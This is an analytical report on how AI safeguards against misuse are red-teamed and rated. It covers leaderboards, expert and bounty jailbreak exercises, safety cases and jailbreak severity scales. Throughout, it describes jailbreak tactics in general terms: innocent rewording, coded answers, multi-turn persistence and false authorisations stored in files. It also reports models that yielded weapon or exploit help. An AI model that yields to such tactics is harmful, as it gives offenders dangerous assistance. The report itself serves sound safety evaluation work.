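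All four companies in FAR.AI's test have since released newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan tested some of these models and found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. FAR.AI did not test this kind of attack.

FAR.AI gave every company the full findings before publication, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Neither the release nor the report includes a reply from any of the companies.

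The companies' handling of outside jailbreak reports is better documented, though mostly by critics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic pay approved researchers to report jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, under strict confidentiality agreements. Anthropic also accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 from anyone. Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme, arguing that they need long-term work across several disciplines, and relies on feedback buttons in its products. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak there in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

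Only the two companies that pay for reports had models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. With four companies, that could be a coincidence, or differences in spending on safeguards could explain both. But a company that doesn't collect reports will probably be slower to learn which public tricks still work on its models.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its results with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which applies to hosted models. Version 1.0 requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or readily discoverable attack using the listed kinds of technique, alone or in combination, can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. It does not cover adaptive attacks.

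The standard doesn't prescribe particular defences. Timm and colleagues recommend several that some developers already use:

- monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity
- filtering input and output with separate systems that can read common encodings and take the whole conversation into account
- training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's
- testing combinations of jailbreaks as well as single ones

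FAR.AI says that failing the test means a model lacks protection its competitors already have, but that a model can pass and still be insecure. The first claim is persuasive for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because two other companies' systems stopped all 1,500 combinations.

Passing is harder to define because the standard gives no number of attempts, hours or dollars for "readily discoverable". A developer could test 1,000 random combinations, find no universal jailbreak and claim to comply, and another tester could then find one among the next 10,000. At the rate implied by the $58 and $278 averages, testing 10,000 random combinations would cost between $37,000 and $50,000, a small expense for a leading developer but more than most low-cost attackers could pay.

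## What expert red-teaming measures and when it understates risk

FAR.AI's red-teamer had to build every attack from a fixed set of parts. In most expert exercises, a developer or government institute instead lets skilled people attack a model however they like, usually in search of a universal jailbreak. The organisers then report how many hours it took to find one, or how long people searched without success.

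### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute tests many of the leading developers' models this way. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that his red team at the institute had broken every leading model it tested.

The team needed 10 minutes to break one model and 7 hours to break another released six months later. These are probably the two models behind the 40-fold difference in expert effort in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the difference an improvement between model generations. But two models are too few to show a trend, and the Institute found the longer times only for certain kinds of request to the best-protected models. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological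 misuse and about ten minutes to get other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies credits engineering work on safeguards for the gains.

The figures for 2026 are in the same range. The team's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours and also worked when the model was acting as an agent on multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Penligent reports that the jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, some of which also took only hours, didn't appear to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks.

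These are hours of work by professionals with their own software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a test in which a model refused a request and the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Better tools reduce the time to a jailbreak even if the safeguards stay the same, so if the team's tools improved between 2025 and 2026, similar times could mean the safeguards improved too.

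### Anthropic's bounties and public challenge

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers with far more people and hours. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first exercise, a two-month bounty programme. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and some motivated newcomers, and 183 actively participated. They had to find one technique that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it earned at least half as many points for detail.

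No one's technique worked on all ten questions, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product.

Anthropic then ran a week-long public challenge with eight questions in February 2025. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The post reports 339 participants, the same number its chart shows passing the first question, so the count may leave out anyone who failed that question.

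*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several successors. The main change was to judge each answer together with its prompt, because attackers had been getting the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless by itself. The final version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

| Exercise | People | Effort | Largest payment | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
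| UK institute on GPT-5.5, 2026 | The institute's red team | 6 hours | Not a bounty | Works on every malicious cyber request in the test | Found |
| Bounty on the classifier prototype | 183 active | About 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | $15,000 per report; $95,000 paid in all | All ten questions, at half the detail | Not found |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | $20,000 prize; $55,000 paid in all | All eight questions with one technique | One found |
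| Bounty on the final successor | Not reported | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | $35,000 | All eight questions, at half the detail | Not found; one attack answered more than five |

Other current bounties cover less of this than their names suggest. OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, but Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) notes that it excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biology. The program also excludes problems that are easy to find or already widely known. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes OpenAI's examples of jailbreaks that don't qualify, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat information easily found with a search engine.

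OpenAI's general bug bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Jailbreakers are more likely to be interested in Gray Swan's contest, which offers $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak the leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### People against defences that had withstood scripts

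Developers pay for human testers partly because automated tests can be badly wrong. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, showed this for four defences applied to Llama 3 8B. Most of their testers, who worked with Scale AI, had already red-teamed at least three leading models before release. They attempted 240 harmful requests from HarmBench through an ordinary chat window. Up to three testers tried each request independently, for up to 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and a language model then checked the successes.

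The developers of one defence, Cygnet, had reported that no automated attack succeeded against it, but the testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks against the other three defences, and the testers' success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than those of all six attacks combined. Successful jailbreaks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

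Automated tests would also have misled a developer choosing between two related defences. Cygnet had withstood automated attacks better than the other defence, but people broke it more often.

Li and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't isolate human skill. Their testers could hold a conversation, while the scripts were limited to one message. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn, so part of the gap must come from the extra turns. Reasoning models can now carry on such conversations themselves, so automated attacks would probably do better today. The study still shows that a near-zero success rate can be very misleading when it covers only attacks that somebody has already programmed.

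### The case for testing only with experts

An expert can type anything a novice can, so if an expert can't get past a model's safeguards, a novice presumably can't either. A developer with a limited budget could then hire a few highly skilled red-teamers and skip the novices. FAR.AI's comparison gives this reasoning some support, since its expert broke both of the models that random search broke.

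The argument is sound as far as it concerns what experts could do. A test only records what they did. To get from a clean test to a bound on novices, a developer needs four things to be true:

- The experts tried simple approaches often enough to notice if they worked.
- The test scored the outcome that an offender would want.
- The experts attacked the same system, with the same kind of access, as the public will have.
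- Their attempts were comparable in number to those of the whole user population.

### Whether experts try simple approaches

Experts also use simple methods. Li and colleagues' testers labelled one tactic "direct request", and it was among those that worked against all four defences. Sharma and colleagues' participants tried role-play and well-known templates from the internet. The alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 seems to have been simpler still. *GPT-5.6*, by the blogger thezvi, describes it as little more than asking the model to fix some code. Finding a flaw to repair it involves much of the same work as finding one to exploit.

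But the rules of a bounty can discourage simple attacks. OpenAI excludes easy and widely known problems, which spares its staff many duplicate reports but also means that nobody gets paid for checking what a low-cost attacker would try first. In the later Anthropic bounties, Cunningham and colleagues increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and reduced them for attacks that answered fewer questions. Under those terms, a red-teamer has little reason to test typing errors and false job titles that might work on one question in eight.

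Some people new to language models can also do things that an expert jailbreaker can't. The chemist described at the start could ask about the hard parts of a synthesis as a student would. Separately, Li and colleagues had their testers try to get the answers to 43 biology questions from a model trained to forget them. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit. Over 240 hours, the testers did much better than the automated attacks, but less well than they had on HarmBench. Li and colleagues suggest that such attacks may require knowledge of the subject. If so, a clean result from red-teamers without that knowledge doesn't show how much a biologist could get.

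A similar problem affected the first Anthropic bounty. One of the two main strategies in the most successful reports was to reword a harmful question so that it looked innocent. Sharma and colleagues thought this exploited the grader more than it defeated the safeguards, because the answers were often less useful than their scores implied. That may be true for a reader who needs every detail spelled out, but a trained chemist might ask this way and be able to fill in what the answer left out.

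### One answer instead of ten

Sharma and colleagues required a universal jailbreak because they were worried about non-experts, who would need detailed and reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. In their simple illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

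The programmer Simon Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. The bounty's results support him. No single report had passing answers to every question, but the most resistant question received a passing answer in four reports, and the easiest did in more than 30.

An offender can switch between techniques, and many don't need all ten answers. Someone who can already manage nine of the ten steps needs help with only one, so the relevant figure for them is the success rate on that question. A finding of "no universal jailbreak" is very weak evidence about that rate. The simple model also treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, but a real process may have one or two steps that stop almost everybody.

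The result also depends on the threshold for a universal jailbreak. Nine reports had passing answers to at least seven of the ten questions, so a threshold of seven would have produced nine universal jailbreaks instead of none. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as a model without safeguards would give, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six even with all their reports combined. By that standard, the prototype held up well against people who needed complete instructions.

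### Testing a different system

An expert exercise usually tests all the safeguards together, so its result may reveal little about safety training. Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of the bounty participants' prompts with different safeguards switched on. About 16% succeeded without safety training, about 14% with it, and 0.5% with both classifiers added as well. The 16% rate was low because participants had often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers. In a separate test on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, safety training alone blocked 14%, and adding classifiers raised this to more than 95%.

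The classifiers provided nearly all the protection in both tests, and they cover only certain subjects. Thousands of hours without a successful attack on weapons questions are no evidence about fraud or harassment, where a novice may face safety training alone. The five hours and ten minutes that the UK team needed on a single model suggest how large the difference can be. The result also doesn't apply to models without such protection. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

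For the jailbreak results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI removed the safeguards it uses in production and attacked its newest model alone. This tests safety training much better than attacking the model with those safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the attacks and graded the answers, and the attackers were mostly other models, so these figures aren't a substitute for testing by outside experts.

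Expert tests can also differ from real attacks in how the model is accessed. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with preset questions and say that other settings remain an open question. Many of the offenders in Talos's logs used coding assistants over long sessions, with a false authorisation stored in a file. An expert who spends 30 minutes in a chat window won't find out whether that works. This limit comes from the test's design, and the UK team's work on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 did include long tasks with tools.

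Finally, the system may change between the test and the release. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the UK team broke GPT-5.5, and the team couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Small faults in the surrounding software can also weaken the safeguards. During the first Anthropic bounty, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after a classifier had flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this error.

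### Rare failures in a large population

A few dozen testers can't try everything that millions of users will type. The earlier example of 500 attempts without a failure, followed by 20,000 from the public, applies even to large expert tests. Suppose that one harmful request in a million gets through because of an odd combination of wording and chance. A test of 198,000 attempts, as many as in the latest Anthropic bounty, has only an 18% chance of including such a failure. If users then send ten million harmful requests, about ten will get through.

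Expert attempts are also less varied than their number suggests, because one person may send thousands of versions of the same idea. Bounties tend to favour failures that happen reliably. Under OpenAI's public programme, an attack that takes over an agent must work at least half the time to qualify. That threshold makes sense for deciding which faults to fix first, but it excludes a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts, however many people run into it.

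OpenAI's multi-turn tests of GPT-6 Astra partly address this problem. The model passes a test of n attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This measures the effect of persistence by a particular set of automated attackers, but not the effect of the variety among a large population of attackers.

How much this condition matters depends on the harm. Few people want to build a biological weapon, and the unskilled ones among them may well make fewer than 198,000 attempts in a year. An expert exercise of that size could cover this population reasonably well, provided the experts also tried what those people would try. Far more people want help with scams or stolen passwords, and no affordable exercise could match the number of requests they send.

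### Hours of discovery and minutes of reuse

Discovery time, even if measured perfectly, is a poor guide to what happens once a jailbreak spreads. Six hours of expert work on GPT-5.5 might produce text that anyone can paste, or a technique that takes practice to apply to each new request. Both would have the same discovery time, but only the pasted text would give a novice the expert's success rate.

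Requiring a universal jailbreak partly tests whether a novice could reuse an expert's technique, since a technique that works on all the questions must be fairly easy to transfer. In Anthropic's public challenge, one participant got through all eight questions, but had to feed the model parts of the answer to the last one and make substantial changes to the jailbreak for some of the others. Anthropic called this a borderline case. A novice with that jailbreak couldn't have got through all eight, because the last question required already knowing part of the answer.

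Experts who report a jailbreak privately also give the developer a chance to fix it before anyone copies it. The time they took to find it is then a fair measure of how long the next attacker will need, but only if the fix works and no similar jailbreak is easy to find. According to Penligent, the UK team expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to turn up jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had fixed.

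### Errors in the other direction

Expert success can make a model look much more vulnerable to ordinary people than it is. The UK team broke every system it tested, but FAR.AI's plain requests got almost nothing from any of the four models it tested, even with ten attempts each. A developer who used the UK result to measure novice risk would have to treat all models as equally vulnerable. A novice who doesn't know the six-hour jailbreak for GPT-5.5 might not find one in sixty hours. In the public challenge, 339 people passed the first question, which asked about safety precautions, and four passed the last.

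The organisers also gave these participants advantages that offenders lack. In the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues explained how the safeguards worked and told participants which answers had passed. The public challenge had a grader that checked answers on demand. An offender would have to test the instructions by following them, which Anthropic points out is far slower and more difficult. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate people who kept triggering them. The grader may have been the biggest advantage for an attacker without domain skill, because it supplied the judgment such a person lacks.

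The jailbreak tax, which hurts novices most, can also be large. Cunningham and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions using two attacks of the kind that had defeated the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The UK team's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 apparently caused no such loss, so developers can't rely on the tax as a defence.

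An expert test can also make a model look stronger than it is if the experts run out of time. If Anthropic had closed its public challenge after five days, it would have reported that nobody had succeeded. In its later bounties, participants needed an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks for the older type of classifier, and 100 hours to find the only one for an improved version. With a limit of 50 hours per person, they would not have found the jailbreak for the improved version.

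The same thing seems to have happened with the next version. Bounty participants sent it 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty then found some, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. Low pay may be part of the explanation. The first bounty paid about $20 per hour of estimated effort, which is low for a skilled professional, and participants who failed got little or nothing.

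Nobody has reported a universal jailbreak for the final version, but the evidence that it is better than earlier versions is weak. Participants found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older type. If the final version were no better than the older type, participants would have found about 3.7 flaws on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes that the flaws were discovered independently and that participants' skill stayed the same, although it probably increased from one bounty to the next.

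### Combining the tests

A script is the cheapest way to test what the least skilled attackers could do. It can send plain requests, small variations and every published jailbreak to the finished product, thousands of times each. This covers the simple approaches that bounties neglect and gives a rough idea of how often rare failures occur. The script should also run against the model without its classifiers, as in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, because otherwise testers can't tell how much of the protection comes from safety training.

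Experts add attacks that no script contains yet, as the Scale AI study showed. They can also explain what went wrong. The AI Security Institute's review of 2025 said that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, which are more useful to a developer than a number of hours. Some experts should be paid for eliciting a single dangerous answer, and some should work through coding agents for days. At least a few should know the harmful subject better than language models. Whatever they find can go into the script's collection of attacks. OpenAI already retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

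Studies of novices, like those described earlier, also measure what people do after a refusal and whether they can use the answers they get. Testers could also give novices an expert's jailbreak and time how long they take to make it work, which would directly measure how easily novices can reuse it. The harmful requests would be replaced with harmless ones that the model has been trained to refuse.

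Public challenges bring in more kinds of people than a developer could hire, and they should run long enough to include attacks that take longer to succeed. But only monitoring after release covers the full range of actual users, including people who would never volunteer for a challenge, and the rare failures that occur among them. The random sample of conversations suggested earlier would also show which simple approaches the testers had overlooked, and the developer could add those to the next round of testing.

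## How safety claims should state attacker effort

Developers turn test results into claims about their models, and most people outside the company see only the claims. For example, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, covers GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It reports that "simple techniques" got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks did not succeed against Anthropic's own Claude models with their safeguards on.

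A summary has to be short, but it is the part that other people repeat, and this one is vague. "Simple" could describe a reworded request or a public jailbreak that took an expert weeks to find. "Did not succeed" could mean 20 failed attempts, which put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 14%, or 2,000, which put it at about 0.15%. The summary also doesn't name the Claude models.

### What a checkable claim includes

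| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and test date | Developers change models and safeguards often, sometimes between the test and the release. |
| Active safeguards | Classifiers can provide nearly all the protection, in which case the result reveals little about safety training. |
| Access | An API lets a script send thousands of requests, and downloaded weights let an attacker remove the refusals. |
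| LLM skill | Experienced jailbreakers start with techniques that most novices have never seen. |
| Domain skill | A chemist can ask about the hard parts in innocent terms and notice mistakes in the answers. |
| Number of people | Different people try different things, so 60 people usually cover more ground than one person working 60 times as long. |
| Hours per person | Some jailbreaks take days to find, and a short test will miss them. |
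| Attempts | A request that fails once may work on the tenth try. |
| Money | Fees, wages and prizes determine who takes part and how long they continue. |
| Tools | A program that applies jailbreaks can replace most of the LLM skill. |
| Jailbreaks known in advance | Copying a jailbreak may take minutes even if finding it took weeks. |
| Success criterion | A safeguard can prevent anyone from getting all ten answers and still give away the one that an offender needs. |
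| Judge error | False alarms make a strong model look weak, and missed successes do the opposite. |
| Upper bound, if nobody succeeded | A clean result from a small test is compatible with many successes among the public. |

The effort in a test should also match the threat. In a 2025 report on its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A test in which people spend half an hour on one question doesn't imitate that attacker, although it might reasonably imitate someone who wants a single phishing email.

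Some organisations already report some of the items in the table. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's tracker gives the share of prompt injections that succeed within 15 attacks, which was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attacks were independent and equally likely to work, those figures would correspond to about 0.16% and 17% per attack. If the number of attacks were left out, a reader could easily compare Google's 2.3% with another company's single-attempt rate and rank the two models in the wrong order.

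MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has a draft benchmark that compares a model's answers with and without widely shared jailbreaks and reports the difference as a "resilience gap". The gap shows how much the jailbreaks contributed, but it can be misleading unless readers also see how often the model complies with harmful requests in each case. A model that already complies with most plain harmful requests can't get much worse under attack, so it may have a smaller gap than a much safer model.

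MLCommons uses the same evaluators for plain and disguised requests. This removes judge error from the comparison only if the evaluators are equally accurate on both, and Vega and colleagues' judge was far less accurate on altered requests than on plain ones.

Judge error matters most for the best-defended models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Misjudging even one refusal in 1,000 as a jailbreak would add about eight false successes to a test of that size, so someone has to recheck each apparent jailbreak.

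### Three claims side by side

The following results all appeared in 2026 and come from tests described in earlier sections.

| | FAR.AI on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic on its final classifier system | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Everything on the hosted service | Safety training and classifiers | Safety training, with production safeguards removed |
| Attackers | A script and one experienced red-teamer | Bounty participants | Mostly other AI models |
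| Effort | 1,500 combinations of mostly public tricks | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts | A set of cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI chose |
| Success criterion | One combination works on at least 75% of a domain's requests | One attack answers all eight questions | The model complies with a request |
| Result | No successes | No successes | The model refused 91.5% of requests |

OpenAI's model is the only one with recorded failures, but this does not show that it is the weakest. OpenAI's criterion was much easier for an attacker to meet. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that would normally surround the model, so its result is the only one of the three that measures safety training alone.

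Of the three tests, FAR.AI's is the closest to a low-cost attack, provided the attacker already has a toolkit. None of them measures what people without LLM skill achieve.

The 91.5% figure is also hard to convert into an attacker's chance of success. If every jailbreak in OpenAI's set had the same independent chance of working, someone who tried ten of them would have a 59% chance of at least one success. But if the successes all came from a few requests that the model handles badly, ten attempts at any other request would all fail. A breakdown of the results by request would distinguish these cases.

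Anthropic's claim is more complete than most because the abstract by Cunningham and colleagues gives both the hours attackers spent and the criterion for success in one sentence. But "comparable in detail to an undefended model" still needs a definition, because an answer with half the detail was enough to count.

### From hours of red-teaming to attackers deterred

To show that a model is safe enough to release, a developer needs, in addition to a list of test conditions, a structured argument that connects the test to the harm it is supposed to prevent. Engineers call such an argument a safety case.

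The UK institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they must stop. It then describes the safeguards, collects evidence about how well they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why all this is sufficient. Naming the attackers before testing makes it harder for a developer to run a convenient test and decide afterwards what it proved.

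*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, follows a hypothetical developer through such an argument. The main idea is that safeguards don't need to be unbreakable. They cost attackers time, and some attackers will give up before paying that cost. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer chooses a harm and the kind of person who might use the model to cause it.
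2. Red-teamers try to get the help that this person would need, and the developer measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards.
3. The developer puts that effort into a model of how many people would attempt the harm, how long they would persist and how often they would succeed.
4. It compares the resulting risk with the level it considers acceptable.
5. After release, it repeats the estimate when new evidence arrives, such as a jailbreak that takes less effort.

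A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the third step works. Suppose that 1,000 people a year start a harmful project, and that everyone who puts in the necessary hours has a 5% chance of success. The project takes 300 hours without AI and 100 hours with an unprotected model. Red-teamers find that it takes an hour and a half to get each of 40 necessary answers past the safeguards, which adds 60 hours.

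| Situation | Hours needed | People willing to spend that long | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 300 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Model without safeguards | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| Model with safeguards | 160 | 80 | 4 |
| Model with safeguards, after a jailbreak spreads | 105 | 190 | 9.5 |

The unprotected model adds 8.5 successes a year to the 1.5 that would happen anyway. With safeguards it adds 2.5, so the safeguards prevent six a year. Once someone posts a working jailbreak, each answer takes seven and a half minutes instead of an hour and a half. Nearly all the protection then disappears, even though the red-teamers' measurement was correct when they made it. If a jailbreak is likely to spread, an argument about low-cost attackers therefore has to use the effort needed to reuse it.

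In this example, the safeguards change the outcome only for the 120 people who would spend 100 hours but not 160. Less patient people would fail even without safeguards, and those willing to spend 160 hours still succeed. The effect is very different for a short task. If a scam email takes ten minutes with an unprotected model, safeguards that add an hour make it take seven times as long, and many people who only wanted something quick would probably stop.

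The weakest input is the third column of the table, because nobody has good data on how many people would spend 160 hours on a serious crime before giving up. If the true number were 150 instead of 80, the expected successes with safeguards would rise from 4 to 7.5. A developer can at least publish the range of assumptions under which its conclusion holds, so that readers can decide whether they believe those assumptions.

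The 5% chance of success is also too simple, because people who give up easily would probably have succeeded less often anyway. The calculation is still more useful than a number of hours alone, because readers can see which assumption to dispute and the developer can see how much a leaked jailbreak would matter.

### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its chapter on safety and security, which concerns the most capable models, commit to safety measures that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. They must also take account of how they release the model, so a refusal that is adequate on a monitored service may not be enough in a model that anyone can download and retrain.

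The Code also says that when evaluators draw out a model's abilities to assess its risks, their methods should at least match what realistic misusers could manage. This guards against evaluators being less skilled than the attackers. The Code leaves evaluators free to use methods beyond a novice's, as it should, because novices may soon have access to jailbreaks developed by experts.

The Code does not define "sufficiently robust" in hours, attempts or money, so two developers could make the same commitment and test against very different attackers. Some flexibility is sensible because a fixed number would go out of date and couldn't suit both biological weapons and phishing. But a regulator could require each developer to state and justify the number it used.

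METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample safety framework based mainly on this chapter of the Code, with example wording and blank sections for a developer to fill in. A standard paragraph on attacker effort would fit easily into such a document.

### Rating a single jailbreak

A robustness claim describes a system before anyone breaks it, so after a break the developer still has to decide how serious it is. There was disagreement about the severity of the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak mentioned earlier, which led to the model's suspension in June 2026.

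According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon prompted Claude Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic reports that every other model it then tested could write the same code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

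Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no special ability. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but neither it nor the government had an agreed scale to appeal to. In July, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up scores on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
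- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and LLM skill it takes to get from the known technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Anthropic ties capability gain to domain skill and ease of weaponisation to LLM skill, the same distinction as between the chemist and the jailbreaker. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability also separate the effort of reusing a jailbreak from the effort of finding it. A jailbreak that took a specialist months to find scores zero on discoverability but can still score high on ease of weaponisation if anyone could use it once they had it.

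The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other known jailbreaks. This rule prevents a developer from playing down a bad result afterwards, although the developer still chooses the four scores.

Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below, so the scale is roughly logarithmic, and adding on it corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. Multiplying makes some sense here because total harm depends on how much help a jailbreak provides, on how many tasks, and to how many people. It also fits Anthropic's rule that if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

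On the capability gain scale, the top score of 4 goes to a jailbreak that produces expert-level output or significantly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. A jailbreak that lets a beginner do what any trained person could already do scores lower. This is a reasonable way to identify new dangers, but it may undervalue a modest gain that reaches a very large number of beginners. Most developers' safety frameworks, by contrast, concentrate on what a model does for people with little skill.

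The axis accounts for one difficulty beginners face, because Anthropic lowers the score when a jailbreak yields many answers and only an expert could pick out the ones that work.

### An invented jailbreak on the scale

Suppose somebody posts a prompt on a public forum. The prompt makes a hosted model check a website for one common type of flaw and then write code to exploit what it finds. Anyone can paste it, and it usually works the first time.

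Discoverability gets the full score because the prompt is public. Ease of weaponisation is high because the user needs no LLM skill and the model completes most of the task. Breadth is low because the prompt works for only one type of flaw, but above zero because it works on many websites.

The rating then depends on capability gain. If free tools already find and exploit this flaw with a single click, the gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. If the existing tools take some training to use, the prompt saves beginners that training but helps experts little, so the gain might be a 1. Almost all of the total would then come from the two axes that measure low effort. If no existing tool or model could find the flaw, the gain could be a 4.

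Because a jailbreak is rated against existing tools, its level can fall over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before then, a model's answer revealing the flaw would have been very valuable to an attacker. Every scanner now detects it, so the same answer would give an attacker no capability gain. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a standard example of a database attack from online tutorials is CJS-0.

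### The Frontier Model Forum's version

By 9 November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had released version 1.0 of an industry-wide Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the framework is open for comment until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on it before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

The four components closely resemble Anthropic's, but each is scored from 0 to 3. The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and the two kinds of ease under likelihood. The table shows the ends of each scale, with scores for the invented forum prompt and for a second invented jailbreak that a specialist found and kept private.

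| Component | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Forum prompt | Specialist's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | Close to what the model could do without safeguards | 1 | 3 |
| Capability scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person must guide the model throughout | A novice can automate an attack with little effort | 3 | 2 |
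| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | 3 | 0 |

Both jailbreaks total 8, but they call for different responses. Low-cost attackers already have the forum prompt, but it doesn't give them much. The specialist's jailbreak could do far more damage, but it hasn't reached them yet. If it leaks, its score for ease of discovery rises from 0 to 3 and its total to 11 out of 12, even though the model hasn't changed. A developer who looked only at the totals would miss the chance to fix it before it leaks.

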